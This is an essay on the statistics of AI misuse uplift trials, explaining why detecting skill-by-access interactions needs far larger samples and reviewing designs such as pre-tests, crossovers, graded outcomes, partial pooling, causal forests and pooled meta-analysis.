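Published advice on the sample size needed to test an interaction varies because the figures fit interactions of different sizes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to expect about 4 times the sample needed for a main effect (here, the average effect of access). The statistician Andrew Gelman puts it at 16 times in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

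The power of a trial is its chance of producing a statistically significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Detecting an average effect of size Δ therefore takes N = (2.8 × 2σ/Δ)² people, and detecting an interaction of size d takes N = (2.8 × 4σ/d)², which is 4(Δ/d)² times as many. The table applies this ratio to four cases with the same average uplift. The first three come from Gelman's follow-up post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023).

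| Uplift in group A | Uplift in group B | Average | Interaction | Sample needed for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times that for the average |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| −10 | 50 | 20 | 60 | Less than half |

Gelman gets his factor of 16 by assuming that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which he considers a reasonable default when a treatment works in much the same way for everybody. The guidelines don't state an assumed size, but their factor of 4 is correct if the interaction is as large as the average effect. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials*, a medical statistics paper, shows the same pattern. The required sample is 664 when the interaction is twice the main effect, 2,656 when the two are equal, and 10,624 when the interaction is half the main effect.

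Interactions are harder to detect than main effects of the same size, though some researchers believe otherwise. The blog post *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) traces their belief to a reputable website's list of misconceptions, which states that with "effect coding" all coefficients of the same size have the same power. That is true but misleading. Effect coding scores each factor as −1 or +1, so the coefficient for access is half of the average effect, while the coefficient for the interaction is a quarter of the interaction. Two equal coefficients therefore describe an interaction twice as large as the average effect, as in the third row of the table.

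It isn't clear how much larger a misuse trial must be to detect an interaction between skill and AI access than to detect the average effect. In all three trials that compared skill groups, the estimated interaction was slightly larger than the average effect, which would imply a trial less than 4 times as large. But an estimate with a large standard error is often far from zero even when the true interaction is small. The Argentine trial of a business-writing task, which had 1,174 participants, is a better guide. Its interaction between education and AI access was about 0.4 times the average effect, so a trial just large enough to detect the average effect would need about 26 times as many participants to detect the interaction.

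Most researchers choose their sample size for the average effect and look at subgroups afterwards. If such a trial has 80% power for the average effect, and the interaction (the difference in effect between two subgroups) is half as large as that effect, the interaction is 0.7 standard errors from zero. Gelman calculated in a 2018 post that the trial then has a 10% chance of detecting it.

### A trial of 160 people

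In a trial of 157 people, Aguirre and colleagues estimated uplift on their easiest attack chain at 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. An example with invented success rates shows how little one can conclude from a gap of that size. Suppose a trial has 160 participants, 40 in each of the four cells.

| | Without the model | With the model | Gain | Standard error | 95% interval |
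|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 28% | 18 points | 8.5 | +1 to +35 |
| Technical users | 50% | 55% | 5 points | 11.2 | −17 to +27 |
| Novices' gain minus technical users' gain | | | 13 points | 14.0 | −15 to +41 |

The last standard error comes from adding up p(1 − p)/40 for the four cells:

√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.28 × 0.72 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45)/40] = 0.14

The interval runs from novices gaining 41 points more than technical users to technical users gaining 15 points more, so it includes no difference at all. If the true gap is 13 points, a trial of this size has about a 15% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 1,460 people, because the standard error would have to fall from 14 points to 4.6 (13/2.8).

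With 40 people per cell, gains of 18 and 5 points can't differ significantly, whatever the success rates. The standard error is smallest when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, for example if novices went from 0% to 18% and technical users from 0% to 5%. Even then, the same formula gives a standard error of 7 points and an interval for the difference between the gains of about −1 to +27, which includes zero.

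Recruiting 1,460 people would be very hard. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to their study of plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. More than 2,000 registered, and vetting left 527 usable red teams, or about 44 for each of the three experimental groups in each of the four domains. If the same share of invitations produced usable results, 1,460 would require more than 19,000 invitations. The Active Site laboratory trial cost $1.9 million for 153 participants, so a version with 1,460 would cost about $18 million at the same cost per participant.

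Even a sample of 1,460 is large enough only if researchers sort everyone into the correct skill group. If they misclassify 20% of each group, the measured gain falls from 18 points to 15.4 (0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 5) for those labelled novices and rises from 5 to 7.6 for those labelled technical users. The gap shrinks from 13 points to 7.8, and the required sample grows to about 4,000. Researchers who sort people by a survey of past laboratory work could easily misclassify that many.

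### When few people succeed

The success rates in this example are moderate, but many misuse tasks are so hard that almost nobody completes them. Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial from pilot simulations, which suggested that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the LLM arm would complete the core sequence of tasks. They needed about 75 people per arm to detect that difference with 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, and they recruited 76 and 77. Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates of 12% and 27%. The actual rates were lower still, at 6.6% in the control arm and 5.2% in the LLM arm.

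Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had much less power than its designers intended. Given the control arm's success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. So almost two-thirds of such trials would fail to detect that a model nearly doubled novices' chances of success, even with all participants analysed together rather than divided by skill.

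Splitting nine successes between skill groups would leave very few in each group. When success is rare, the precision of an odds ratio depends mainly on the number of people who succeed. This is because the standard error of its logarithm is the square root of the sum of 1/(number of people) over every combination of arm and result, and the smallest counts contribute most to that sum. If the four combinations of arm and skill group had 2, 2, 2 and 3 successes among about 38 people each, the standard error for the logarithm of the ratio between the two skill groups' odds ratios would be about 1.4. The 95% interval would run from a fifteenth of the estimated ratio to 15 times it.

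Percentage points can make such a trial look more precise than it is. The interval for the overall difference was −9.9 to +6.9 points, or about 8 points either way. It would have been about 16 points either way if half of the participants had succeeded. But only 6.6% succeeded without AI, so the narrower interval still does not rule out AI more than doubling the success rate.

A pilot study is a poor guide to the effect size researchers should plan for. *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical pilot with 200 patients, in which 94% of the treated group and 90% of the control group survive. The estimated effect is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4 points. If the true effect is 1 point, a team that plans for 4 will recruit a sixteenth of the people it needs. If the team also wants to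 detect an interaction half as large as the true effect, it needs another 16 times as many people, or about 250 times the number it first planned to recruit.

Gelman and colleagues suggest starting from the effect researchers expect when a treatment works as intended, then allowing for people it helps less or not at all. By default, they divide the ideal effect by four. If the 21.6-point gain in the Active Site plan described a model working as intended, this rule would give an average uplift of 5.4 points. The default comes from medicine and social science and may not suit AI, but it shows how easily planning around an optimistic effect can leave a trial too small to answer even its main question.

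### How subgroup results mislead

Small trials often end with a non-significant interaction, and readers may take this to mean that uplift is the same at every skill level. In the 160-person example, the interaction has a P value of 0.35, although the true gap could be 30 points. To support a claim of equal uplift, researchers must choose the largest gap they consider unimportant and show that the data exclude anything larger. Statisticians call this equivalence testing, and the guidelines recommend considering it when researchers expect little or no effect. Equivalence testing needs even more participants. If the limit is 10 points, the true gap is zero and success rates are near 50%, a trial needs about 3,400 people for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence.

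The opposite mistake is to test each group separately and conclude that the groups differ because only one result is significant. In the example, the novices' gain is significant (P = 0.035) and the technical users' gain is not (P = 0.65). Someone could then report that AI helps novices but not technical users, even though the data are compatible with equal gains.

A trial can easily seem to show that a model helps only one skill group when it helps both. Suppose a model helps two equal-sized groups equally, and the trial has 80% power to detect the average effect. Each group alone has only about 51% power, so exactly one of the two results will be significant in about half of such trials. The guidelines tell researchers to test the difference directly with an interaction term.

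In the Active Site data, the odds ratios linking nonverbal reasoning to success at growing cells were nearly the same in the control and LLM arms, and the interaction test showed no sign of a difference. But the association was significant in the control arm (P = 0.020) and not in the LLM arm (P = 0.075), which could be misread as evidence that chatbots had made reasoning ability less important.

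Researchers can also go wrong by testing many subgroups and reporting the one with the largest difference. If uplift doesn't depend on any of ten unrelated traits, the chance that at least one interaction reaches significance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. In a trial with a standard error of 14 points, the largest of the ten gaps would typically be about 26 points, twice the gap in the example. Hong and colleagues tested four interactions and found none that was significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 19%.

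Even when the difference is real, focusing on significant results exaggerates it. In the 160-person trial, only an estimate above 27 points can be significant in the right direction, so any such estimate is at least twice the true gap of 13 points, and the average would be about 35. Gelman's 2018 post gives a similar figure for a trial with 10% power, where significant estimates are on average more than three times too large.

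Selecting for significant results can also reverse the sign of the estimated difference. If novices gain 5 points more than technical users, about one in six significant results from a trial of this size will show technical users gaining more. An official who trusted such a result might concentrate safeguards on technical users, even though novices gain more.

Researchers are most tempted to search for subgroup effects after a disappointing main result. In his 2023 post, Gelman describes interactions as an "escape valve" for researchers whose main effect doesn't appear. One of his examples is a study that linked the fatness of men's arms to their political attitudes, but only after taking account of their parents' social and economic status. Uplift researchers also have many ways to divide participants, including by field of study, AI literacy and hours of use, and they can choose which score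 separates novices from everyone else.

### Credibility tests from medicine

Medical researchers have had the same problem for decades, because a drug that fails overall often seems to work in some group of patients. Several checklists now help them judge such claims. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* uses one with four questions about the study's design, two about the analysis and four about the wider context. The checklist produces no final score, so reviewers still have to weigh the answers.

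A newer tool, ICEMAN, has five core questions for randomised trials. According to *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, they include whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference in advance, whether earlier evidence supports it, and whether a test for interaction suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* adds that not cutting a continuous characteristic into categories counts in an analysis's favour under ICEMAN. This matters for skill because researchers who can choose where "novice" ends can try several cut-offs and keep the one that gives the most striking result.

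*How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* is stricter. It sets three conditions that a subgroup result must meet before it can influence treatment guidelines:

- the trial's main outcome showed a meaningful benefit across everyone whom the researchers randomised
- the characteristic was fixed before randomisation
- the interaction test showed a meaningful difference, which the paper considers sure if P is below 0.05 and plausible if P is between 0.05 and 0.15

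The last two conditions suit uplift trials, but the first does not. That condition stops doctors from prescribing a failed drug because one subgroup seemed to benefit by chance. In misuse research, a model that has no effect on average but greatly helps a small group is among the cases officials most need to know about. In the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser, the average effect was close to zero, while the estimates for stronger and weaker owners had opposite signs. When the average effect is null, uplift researchers should be suspicious of a subgroup result but should not automatically discard it.

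On these criteria, the claim that less skilled people gain more is still weak. Earlier evidence offers some support, since AI narrowed gaps between workers in most trials of ordinary jobs. Hong and colleagues also named biology experience as a possible moderator before they knew who was in which arm. But their interaction test gave P = 0.27, well above even the "plausible" range. The paper on tumour characteristics sorts subgroup claims into four grades: no claim, a suggestion, a likely effect and a strong claim. The evidence from RAND and Active Site justifies a suggestion. Aguirre and colleagues claim about that much, writing that the larger estimates for novices "may be indicative" of a skill-levelling effect.

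### Decisions that cannot wait

Officials and developers often have to act before anyone can run a trial with 1,460 participants. RAND published the results of its human trial on 28 May 2026. Within a month, Sperisen and colleagues reported that AI available in April had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than 2025 models had. Anyone who waited for a significant interaction between skill and access to 2025 chatbots would have had a result about outdated models.

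Decision-makers can still learn from a small trial by checking which effects its confidence interval excludes. In the 160-person example, the technical users' interval runs from −17 to +27 points. This is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't raise their success rate by 30 points, which is enough for officials who would restrict it only for a gain that large. But the interval includes both zero and a 10-point gain, so officials who would act on a gain of 10 points can't decide from this trial, and they should not be reassured by its non-significant result.

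Hong and colleagues combine data from all the tasks to estimate that LLMs multiply novices' chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This makes an average increase of more than 2.6-fold unlikely for mid-2025 models, but some participants could have gained more. If half of them gained nothing and both halves had the same unaided success rate, the other half's chance of success could have risen 4.2-fold without pushing the average above 2.62.

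An interval can also be more informative in one direction than the other. One example is the interval for the interaction between biology experience and access in the cell-growing task. It includes odds ratios for access that are anywhere from almost 90% lower to 85% higher for a novice with experience one standard deviation above average than for a novice one standard deviation below. The trial therefore gives some evidence against the idea that a little laboratory experience greatly increases uplift, but hardly any against the idea that it greatly reduces uplift.

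Decision-makers also need to avoid rules whose outcome depends more on the size of the trial than on the model. A small trial will nearly always reassure them if they assume that uplift is zero until a trial proves otherwise, and nearly always alarm them if they assume that it is dangerous until a trial excludes danger. They can instead decide beforehand how large an uplift would matter, and use other evidence, such as what the model achieves alone, when the interval contains both harmless and worrying values.

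The guidelines recommend choosing such thresholds in advance and reporting effect sizes with 95% intervals. They also recommend treating P values as a continuous measure of evidence, graded as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong". For new claims about the effects of AI, they set a threshold of P < 0.005, which would raise the required sample in the example from 1,460 to about 2,500. This threshold is a sensible protection against false discoveries in a young field, but it makes missed effects more common, and a missed effect can be the more serious error in misuse research.

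Many decisions don't depend on the interaction. A developer that has promised to prevent meaningful help to novices needs to know how much novices gain, whether or not experts gain more. At the success rates in the example, a trial with about 140 novices and no technical users would have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' 18-point gain.

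## Designs and estimators that get more from few participants

In the 160-person example, properly comparing the uplift of novices and technical users would take about 1,460 people. Researchers can reduce that number by choosing more carefully whom they recruit, what they measure and how they analyse the results. Some of these changes have almost no drawbacks, while others depend on assumptions that may be wrong.

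### Measuring skill before assigning access

A short practical test before random assignment gives every participant a skill score that AI access can't have affected. It also makes uplift estimates more precise by explaining some of the variation in results. If pre-test scores correlate at 0.5 with final scores, adjusting for them removes a quarter of the variance, so 120 people give as precise an average effect as 160 would without the test.

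A noisy pre-test makes it harder to compare results by skill. If only 70% of the variance in its scores reflects real differences in skill, a trial needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as many people to detect the same trend. Reducing the noise with a longer test may therefore cost less than recruiting more people.

Researchers can then sort people into skill bands and randomise within each band, using blocks that keep the arms equal in size. This matters most for small bands. If a coin toss assigns each of ten experts to an arm, there is an 11% chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2. An 8 to 2 split raises the variance of the experts' estimated uplift by 56% compared with an even split. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues stratified only by morning or afternoon session, to ensure enough laboratory space. By chance, the LLM arm had 12 people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's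 degree, and the control arm had three.

The 2026 framework *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls AI literacy and domain expertise the "strongest expected moderators" of AI's effects. The table compares the Active Site trial, which predates the framework, with the framework's main advice on differences between users.

| Guideline | Active Site trial |
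|---|---|
| Measure AI literacy and domain competence before randomisation, using a task as well as self-reports | Surveyed experience at the fifth session |
| In trials of under 500 people, randomise in blocks within strata such as expertise | Simple randomisation within two session times |
| Name the subgroups and outcomes in advance | Named three traits before unblinding and added measures of tool use later |
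| Test for differences with interaction terms | Did so |
| Recruit enough people for planned subgroup analyses, or say that the trial is too small | Called the analyses exploratory and the trial underpowered |

These rules are sensible, although nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies. Researchers following the guidelines should also separate confirmatory subgroup analyses from exploratory ones. A confirmatory analysis of skill has to name the scale as well as the trait, because uplift can rise with skill when measured in percentage points but fall when measured as a ratio. For example, a plan could specify the change in percentage-point uplift for each extra ten points on the pre-test, with completion of the whole task as the outcome.

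### Keeping skill continuous

Researchers often turn a skill score into two groups, which wastes information. If half of N participants have access and uplift changes in a straight line with skill, the standard error of the slope is

2σ/(√N × standard deviation of skill)

where σ is the standard deviation of results among people with the same skill and access. With two equal groups scored 0 and 1, the standard deviation of skill is 0.5, which gives the 4σ/√N used for the two-group comparison.

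Now suppose that skill follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that uplift changes by d for each unit.

1. Using the full scores, the slope d has a standard error of 2σ/√N, so it is 0.5 × d√N/σ standard errors from zero.
2. After a split at the median, the average person in the upper half is 0.8 above the mean and the average person in the lower half is 0.8 below it. The groups' uplifts therefore differ by 1.6d, with a standard error of 4σ/√N, which puts the difference only 0.4 × d√N/σ standard errors from zero.
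3. Information grows with the square of this number. The exact ratio is 2/π, or 64%, so the split discards 36% of the information about the trend.

For a trial of 160 people, that is like sending 58 of them home.

Splitting participants at the median is still common. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan an experiment in which programmers repair security flaws with and without a chatbot. Participants will rate their Python and security experience from 1 to 5. The researchers will add the two ratings, split people at the median, and test whether each half finds the chatbot helpful. The split loses information, and testing the halves separately can't show whether they differ.

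Fitting a straight line assumes that uplift changes with skill at a constant rate, but uplift may peak at intermediate skill. Researchers can fit a curve to continuous skill scores, whereas comparing two skill groups can only show whether uplift rises or falls between them.

### Recruiting at both ends of the range

The standard error formula also shows whom to recruit. A wider spread of skill makes the slope estimate more precise, and the spread is widest when half the participants come from each end of the range. The table scales skill from −1 to +1 and gives the number of people needed for equal precision.

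| Recruitment | Variance of skill | People needed | Can it reveal a peak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the range | 1/3 | 300 | Yes |
| A third at each end and a third in the middle | 2/3 | 150 | Yes |
| Half at each end | 1 | 100 | No |

Recruiting only at the ends of the skill range cuts the sample to a third, but it can miss the most important result. In the earlier example of a constant shift in log-odds, uplift was 46 points in the middle and 10 points at both ends, so a trial of the ends alone would suggest that skill makes no difference.

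The three-group design is a reasonable compromise. With 160 people, it would have just under an 80% chance of detecting that peak. Detecting a flatter peak would require more people.

Extreme groups cause two other problems. The mix of participants in such a trial may not match any real population, so estimating a population's average uplift requires reweighting the results. Also, because of regression to the mean, groups chosen for very high or very low pre-test scores will be closer in true skill than their scores suggest. A second short test after selection would show how much closer.

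### Using people as their own controls

In a crossover trial, each participant does some tasks with the model and others without it. Comparing a person's two sets of results removes the effect of stable traits, such as general ability or patience. If a person's results on two tasks have correlation ρ, a crossover needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms.

| Design, with a correlation of 0.5 | People needed for equal precision on average uplift |
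|---|---|
| Separate arms, one task each | 160 |
| Everyone does one task unaided, then separate arms for a second | 120 |
| Crossover, one task with the model and one without | 40 |

The same approach also reduces the number of participants needed to estimate the interaction between skill and access, but here ρ is the correlation among people of equal skill, which is lower. If ρ were 0.2, the 1,460-person trial would need about 580 people.

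The danger is carry-over, where access during one task changes performance on a later one. A participant who learns a technique from a chatbot still knows it after access ends, so the later result is no longer Y(0). Waiting between sessions, as medical researchers do to let a drug leave the body, doesn't reliably solve this because people may remember the technique.

Biolo and colleagues say that their crossover, for which they plan to recruit 60 freelance developers, neutralises carry-over and learning effects. This is the order of tasks for their two groups:

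| Group | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Alone | AI | Alone | AI | Alone | AI |
| B | AI | Alone | AI | Alone | AI | Alone |

Steady improvement with practice cancels out, since each test task has one group working alone and the other with AI. But any carry-over from AI would bias the result, because in both groups every unaided test task comes straight after a task with AI. If AI raises success from 20% to 50%, and having just used it raises unaided success to 30%, the trial will measure an uplift of 20 points instead of 30. The researchers chose test tasks that need different kinds of repair, so people can't reuse a particular fix, but they could still pick up general habits, such as how to look for a flaw.

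Carry-over can also distort the comparison between skill levels. Suppose novices truly gain 30 points and experts 20. If novices keep 10 points' worth of what they learned and experts keep nothing, both groups will appear to gain 20.

According to the protocol, a crossover also holds baseline skill constant, so the analysis of speed and security doesn't need to separate people by skill. That is true for the average effect, but researchers can find out whether the effect differs between skilled and unskilled people only by relating each person's gain to a skill score.

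Crossovers therefore suit short, unrelated tasks but not an eight-week laboratory trial. For longer work, a safer design is to have everyone do one task unaided and then randomise access to the model for a second. The study of attack plans by Gupta and colleagues came close to this design, but it had no group that revised its plans without the model.

### Recording partial progress

When almost nobody finishes a task, a record of success or failure contains little information. Researchers can instead record how far each person got. Hong and colleagues did this for four laboratory tasks with a proportional-odds model, which for each task has the form

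log-odds of getting at least as far as step k = cₖ + b·access

Each step has its own difficulty, cₖ, but the effect of access, b, is the same for every step, so the model assumes that access multiplies the odds of reaching each step by the same factor. The estimated probability that access helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

A standard approximation shows how much a graded outcome can reduce the number of participants needed. The information about b is proportional to 1 minus the sum of p³, where each p is the share of people who end at a given level. If 6% succeed and 94% fail, this is 1 − 0.06³ − 0.94³ = 0.17. If people spread evenly over five levels, it is 1 − 5 × 0.2³ = 0.96. The graded outcome would therefore need less than a fifth as many participants as the pass/fail one.

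The saving depends on access helping equally at every step, which trials give reasons to doubt. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of each attack chain. In the Active Site trial, the LLM arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, and the exception was the final step of a task. A single estimate of b could therefore be positive because a model helps people start, even if it doesn't help them finish.

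The same problem affects comparisons by skill. If a model helps novices with early steps and experts with late ones, a single interaction term will average the two patterns and may show no difference between the groups. Completion should remain the main outcome for misuse, with graded results showing which steps the model helped with.

### Partial pooling

Once the data are in, researchers can choose between two extremes. They can estimate each skill group separately, which gives noisy results, or combine everyone, which assumes that uplift is the same for all. Partial pooling is a compromise that draws each group's estimate towards a common mean, and draws noisy estimates further:

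pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × common mean

w = ω²/(ω² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the group's own estimate, and ω is the standard deviation of true uplift between groups.

In the 160-person example, novices gained 18 points with a standard error of 8.5, and technical users gained 5 points with a standard error of 11.2. Suppose ω is 5 points.

1. The novices' weight is 25/(25 + 8.5²) = 0.26, and the technical users' weight is 25/(25 + 11.2²) = 0.17.
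2. The common mean gives more weight to the more precise estimate and comes to 12.9 points.
3. The novices' pooled estimate is 0.26 × 18 + 0.74 × 12.9 = 14 points, and the technical users' is 0.17 × 5 + 0.83 × 12.9 = 12 points.

The gap between the groups shrinks from 13 points to less than 3, mostly because of the choice of ω. If true uplift varies between groups with a standard deviation of 5, two groups will typically differ by about 7 points (5√2), so a gap of 13 is probably mostly luck. Someone who expects larger differences will get a different answer from the same data.

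| Assumed ω | Novices | Technical users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone has the same uplift) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 15.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 17.1 | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| No pooling | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Two groups are too few to show which row is right. The observed gap is smaller than its standard error of 14 points, so software that estimates ω by maximum likelihood would set it to zero and report that both groups gained 13.2 points. The intervals can also mislead, because their precision may come mostly from the assumed ω. With ω at 5, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −10 to +15 points, compared with −15 to +41 from the data alone, but that value of ω implies a range of −14 to +14 before any data are collected.

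A sensitivity analysis would repeat the calculation over a range of values for ω, as in the table, and report whether the decision changes. Officials whose threshold for acting is a gap of 10 points would act only if they assumed a large ω, and they should know that this assumption didn't come from the trial. With eight or ten groups, or results on several tasks, the data begin to provide some information about ω.

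Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can make the estimate for an unusual group less accurate. If a model gives one small group a very large uplift, pooling will pull that group's estimate down towards the others, and in misuse research that group may matter most. Researchers who expect uplift to rise or fall with skill can pool towards a trend line instead of a common mean, and they should also publish the unpooled estimates.

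### What varies in the Active Site model

Hong and colleagues used partial pooling to reach their estimate that LLMs multiply novices' chance of success at a typical laboratory task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). Their model gives an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. They chose the analysis after seeing the results, and they describe the model in words. Written as a formula, it amounts to

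log-odds that person i succeeds at task k = aₖ + uᵢ + bₖ·access

Here aₖ is how easy task k is, uᵢ is person i's general ability, and bₖ is the effect of access on task k. The model assumes that the five values of bₖ come from a common distribution, so the estimate for a task with few successes also uses data from the other tasks. This pools information across tasks, not across people with different levels of skill.

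The ability term, uᵢ, accounts for some people being better at laboratory work than others. It shifts a person's log-odds by the same amount with and without access, so in this model access has the same effect on everyone's log-odds for a given task. Percentage-point uplift can still differ between people, but only because they start from different success rates. We therefore can't tell from the 1.42 whether skilled people gain more.

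Allowing ability to vary clearly improved the predictions. The researchers compared four models by how well each predicted results left out of the fit, where a higher score is better. The models with an ability term scored about −309 and −311, and those without it scored about −363 and −365. Partial pooling across tasks improved the score by only about 2.

A model in which the effect of access also varies between people needs one more term:

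log-odds = aₖ + uᵢ + (bₖ + vᵢ)·access

The new term, vᵢ, is the difference between person i's gain and the average gain. The trial could not have estimated its spread reliably, because each participant worked in only one arm. The control arm gives the spread of uᵢ, and the LLM arm gives the spread of uᵢ + vᵢ. If both have a standard deviation of 1, access may have had the same effect on everyone, but vᵢ could also have a standard deviation of 1 if its correlation with ability is −0.5. In the second case, with an average effect of 0.5, access would reduce the chances of 31% of participants, and the two arms would look the same as if it had reduced nobody's.

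Researchers can estimate this spread when the same people work many times in both conditions. *Communicating causal effect heterogeneity* (Vuorre, Kay and Bolger, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 59 people judged whether positive and negative words described them. On average, people were about 15% faster with positive words, an effect of −0.16 in log reaction time. The standard deviation of the effect between people was 0.12 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.16), which implies that 90% of people have effects between −0.36 and +0.04. The experiment had fewer than half as many participants as the Active Site trial, but it recorded about 22 usable responses from each person, covering both kinds of word. Vuorre and colleagues warn that a range calculated from the best estimates alone is too narrow, because the average and the standard deviation are both uncertain.

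An eight-week laboratory trial can't copy that design, but its analysis can include terms for measured skill and for skill × access. Hong and colleagues tested for moderators only on the cell-growing task, but a hierarchical model with a skill × access term could have used data from all five tasks. The gain in precision would probably be modest, since the other tasks had few successes, but the model would make better use of the same data.

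### Causal forests and meta-learners

Researchers can use machine learning to look for differences in uplift across many traits at once, without specifying the pattern in advance. Meta-learners do this by reusing ordinary prediction models, and the main versions differ in how they combine those models.

- A T-learner fits one model to the people with access and another to the control arm. It predicts each person's result with both models and subtracts.
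- An S-learner fits one model to everybody, with access as one of the inputs. It makes two predictions for each person, with access switched on and off, and subtracts.
- An X-learner starts with the T-learner's two models. For each person with access, it subtracts the predicted unaided result from the actual result, and for each control participant it subtracts the actual result from the predicted result with access. It then fits new models to these estimated gains and averages their predictions.

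In small samples, the T-learner's two models make separate errors, which combine when it subtracts one prediction from the other. If each prediction is off by about 10 points, predicted uplift will be off by about 14, so people can seem to differ greatly even when access helps them all equally. The S-learner tends to understate such differences, also in small samples, because its model may give access little or no weight when the effect looks weak. The X-learner is most useful when one arm is much larger than the other, which is rare in uplift trials.

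A causal forest estimates uplift directly.

1. It draws a random subsample of participants, often half of them, and divides it in two.
2. Using the first part, it grows a decision tree. At each branch, it chooses the trait and cut-off that make estimated uplift differ most between the two sides.
3. It sends the second part down the tree and compares people with and without access in each final group, or leaf. Using different people for this step stops the tree from treating the luck that shaped its branches as a real effect.
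4. It repeats this for thousands of subsamples.
5. To estimate τ(x), it compares people with and without access across the whole trial, giving most weight to those who most often share a leaf with someone who has traits x.

In a large sample, this can reveal patterns that nobody had hypothesized, such as a peak at intermediate skill only among people with high AI literacy. The two customer-support studies, with more than 5,000 agents each, were large enough for such a search.

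In a trial of 150 people, a tree's leaves are too small to estimate uplift precisely. Each tree uses a random half of the participants, and only about 38 of those 75 people are left for estimating effects. A tree with four leaves then has nine or ten people in each, or about five per arm. At a 50% success rate, the standard error of uplift in a leaf is 32 percentage points. With 5,000 people, the same tree would have about 156 per arm in each leaf and a standard error of under 6 points. Averaging thousands of trees reduces the variation from subsampling, but it doesn't remove the error from having only 150 people, because every tree draws on the same people.

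Researchers can check a forest by holding back some participants, sorting them by predicted uplift and comparing the actual uplift of the top and bottom halves. In a small trial, the forest and this check both fail because there are too few participants. With 75 people held back and a 50% success rate, the difference in uplift between the halves has a standard error of 23 percentage points. Few uplift studies have more than 1,000 participants, and for the rest, a regression with one interaction named in advance is a better choice.

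### Combining participants from several trials

If one team can't recruit enough people, several teams can combine their data. In the 160-person example, the interaction has a standard error of 14 points. About nine trials of that size would together have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point gap, assuming the true gap is the same in every trial. If it varies between trials with a standard deviation of 8 points, it would take about 12 trials.

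Averages from each trial aren't enough to show how uplift varies with skill, because trials also differ in other ways. Suppose one trial gives novices a strong model and finds a gain of 20 points, and another gives experts a weak model and finds a gain of 5. Comparing the two suggests that skill reduces uplift by 15 points, although uplift may not change with skill in either trial. With participant-level data, researchers can compare more and less skilled people within each trial, where everyone had the same models, and then combine those comparisons across trials.

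Jane works through this kind of analysis, with code, in *Individual Person Data (IPD) Meta-Analysis with Beta Regression*. The data come from crossover studies in which people memorised word pairs and were tested on them before and after sleeping with real or sham stimulation. These studies are easy to combine because they share a treatment and an outcome, recall of word pairs.

Uplift trials have too little in common for combining them to help much. The two public laboratory trials of novices used tasks of very different lengths, and the smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had only ten participants. Neither recruited experienced biologists, so combining them would slightly improve the estimate for novices and give no estimate for anyone else. That paper adds that such studies are hard to carry out well and can take months to plan and run,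 so many more are unlikely soon.

Differences between models are harder to handle than differences between tasks, because models change faster than trials can accumulate. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available in April 2026 were much more capable than the chatbots of 2025, so an average over trials from both years would not describe any real model. Researchers could include the model's capability in the analysis, but if each trial tests a different model, they can't separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else that differs between trials.

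Trials also lack a common measure of skill. Hong and colleagues used a 30-point survey of laboratory experience, Aguirre and colleagues used two tiers, and OpenAI's 2024 trial compared students with people who had doctorates. Converting these measures to standard deviations doesn't make them comparable, since one standard deviation among beginners is a much smaller difference in ability than one in a group that runs from beginners to experts. If every trial in a field included the same short pre-test, later researchers could place all participants on one scale.

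Secrecy limits which results researchers can combine. Three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews will probably never become public, and Paskov and colleagues note that published studies often leave out details of their methods for safety reasons. If companies are more willing to publish reassuring results, a combined estimate of uplift would be too low. The practitioners suggested libraries of standard tasks, shared conventions for control groups, fixed snapshots of models and information-security rules for sensitive findings. Standard tasks and model snapshots would help most in making trials comparable, though a snapshot soon no longer reflects the models attackers can use.

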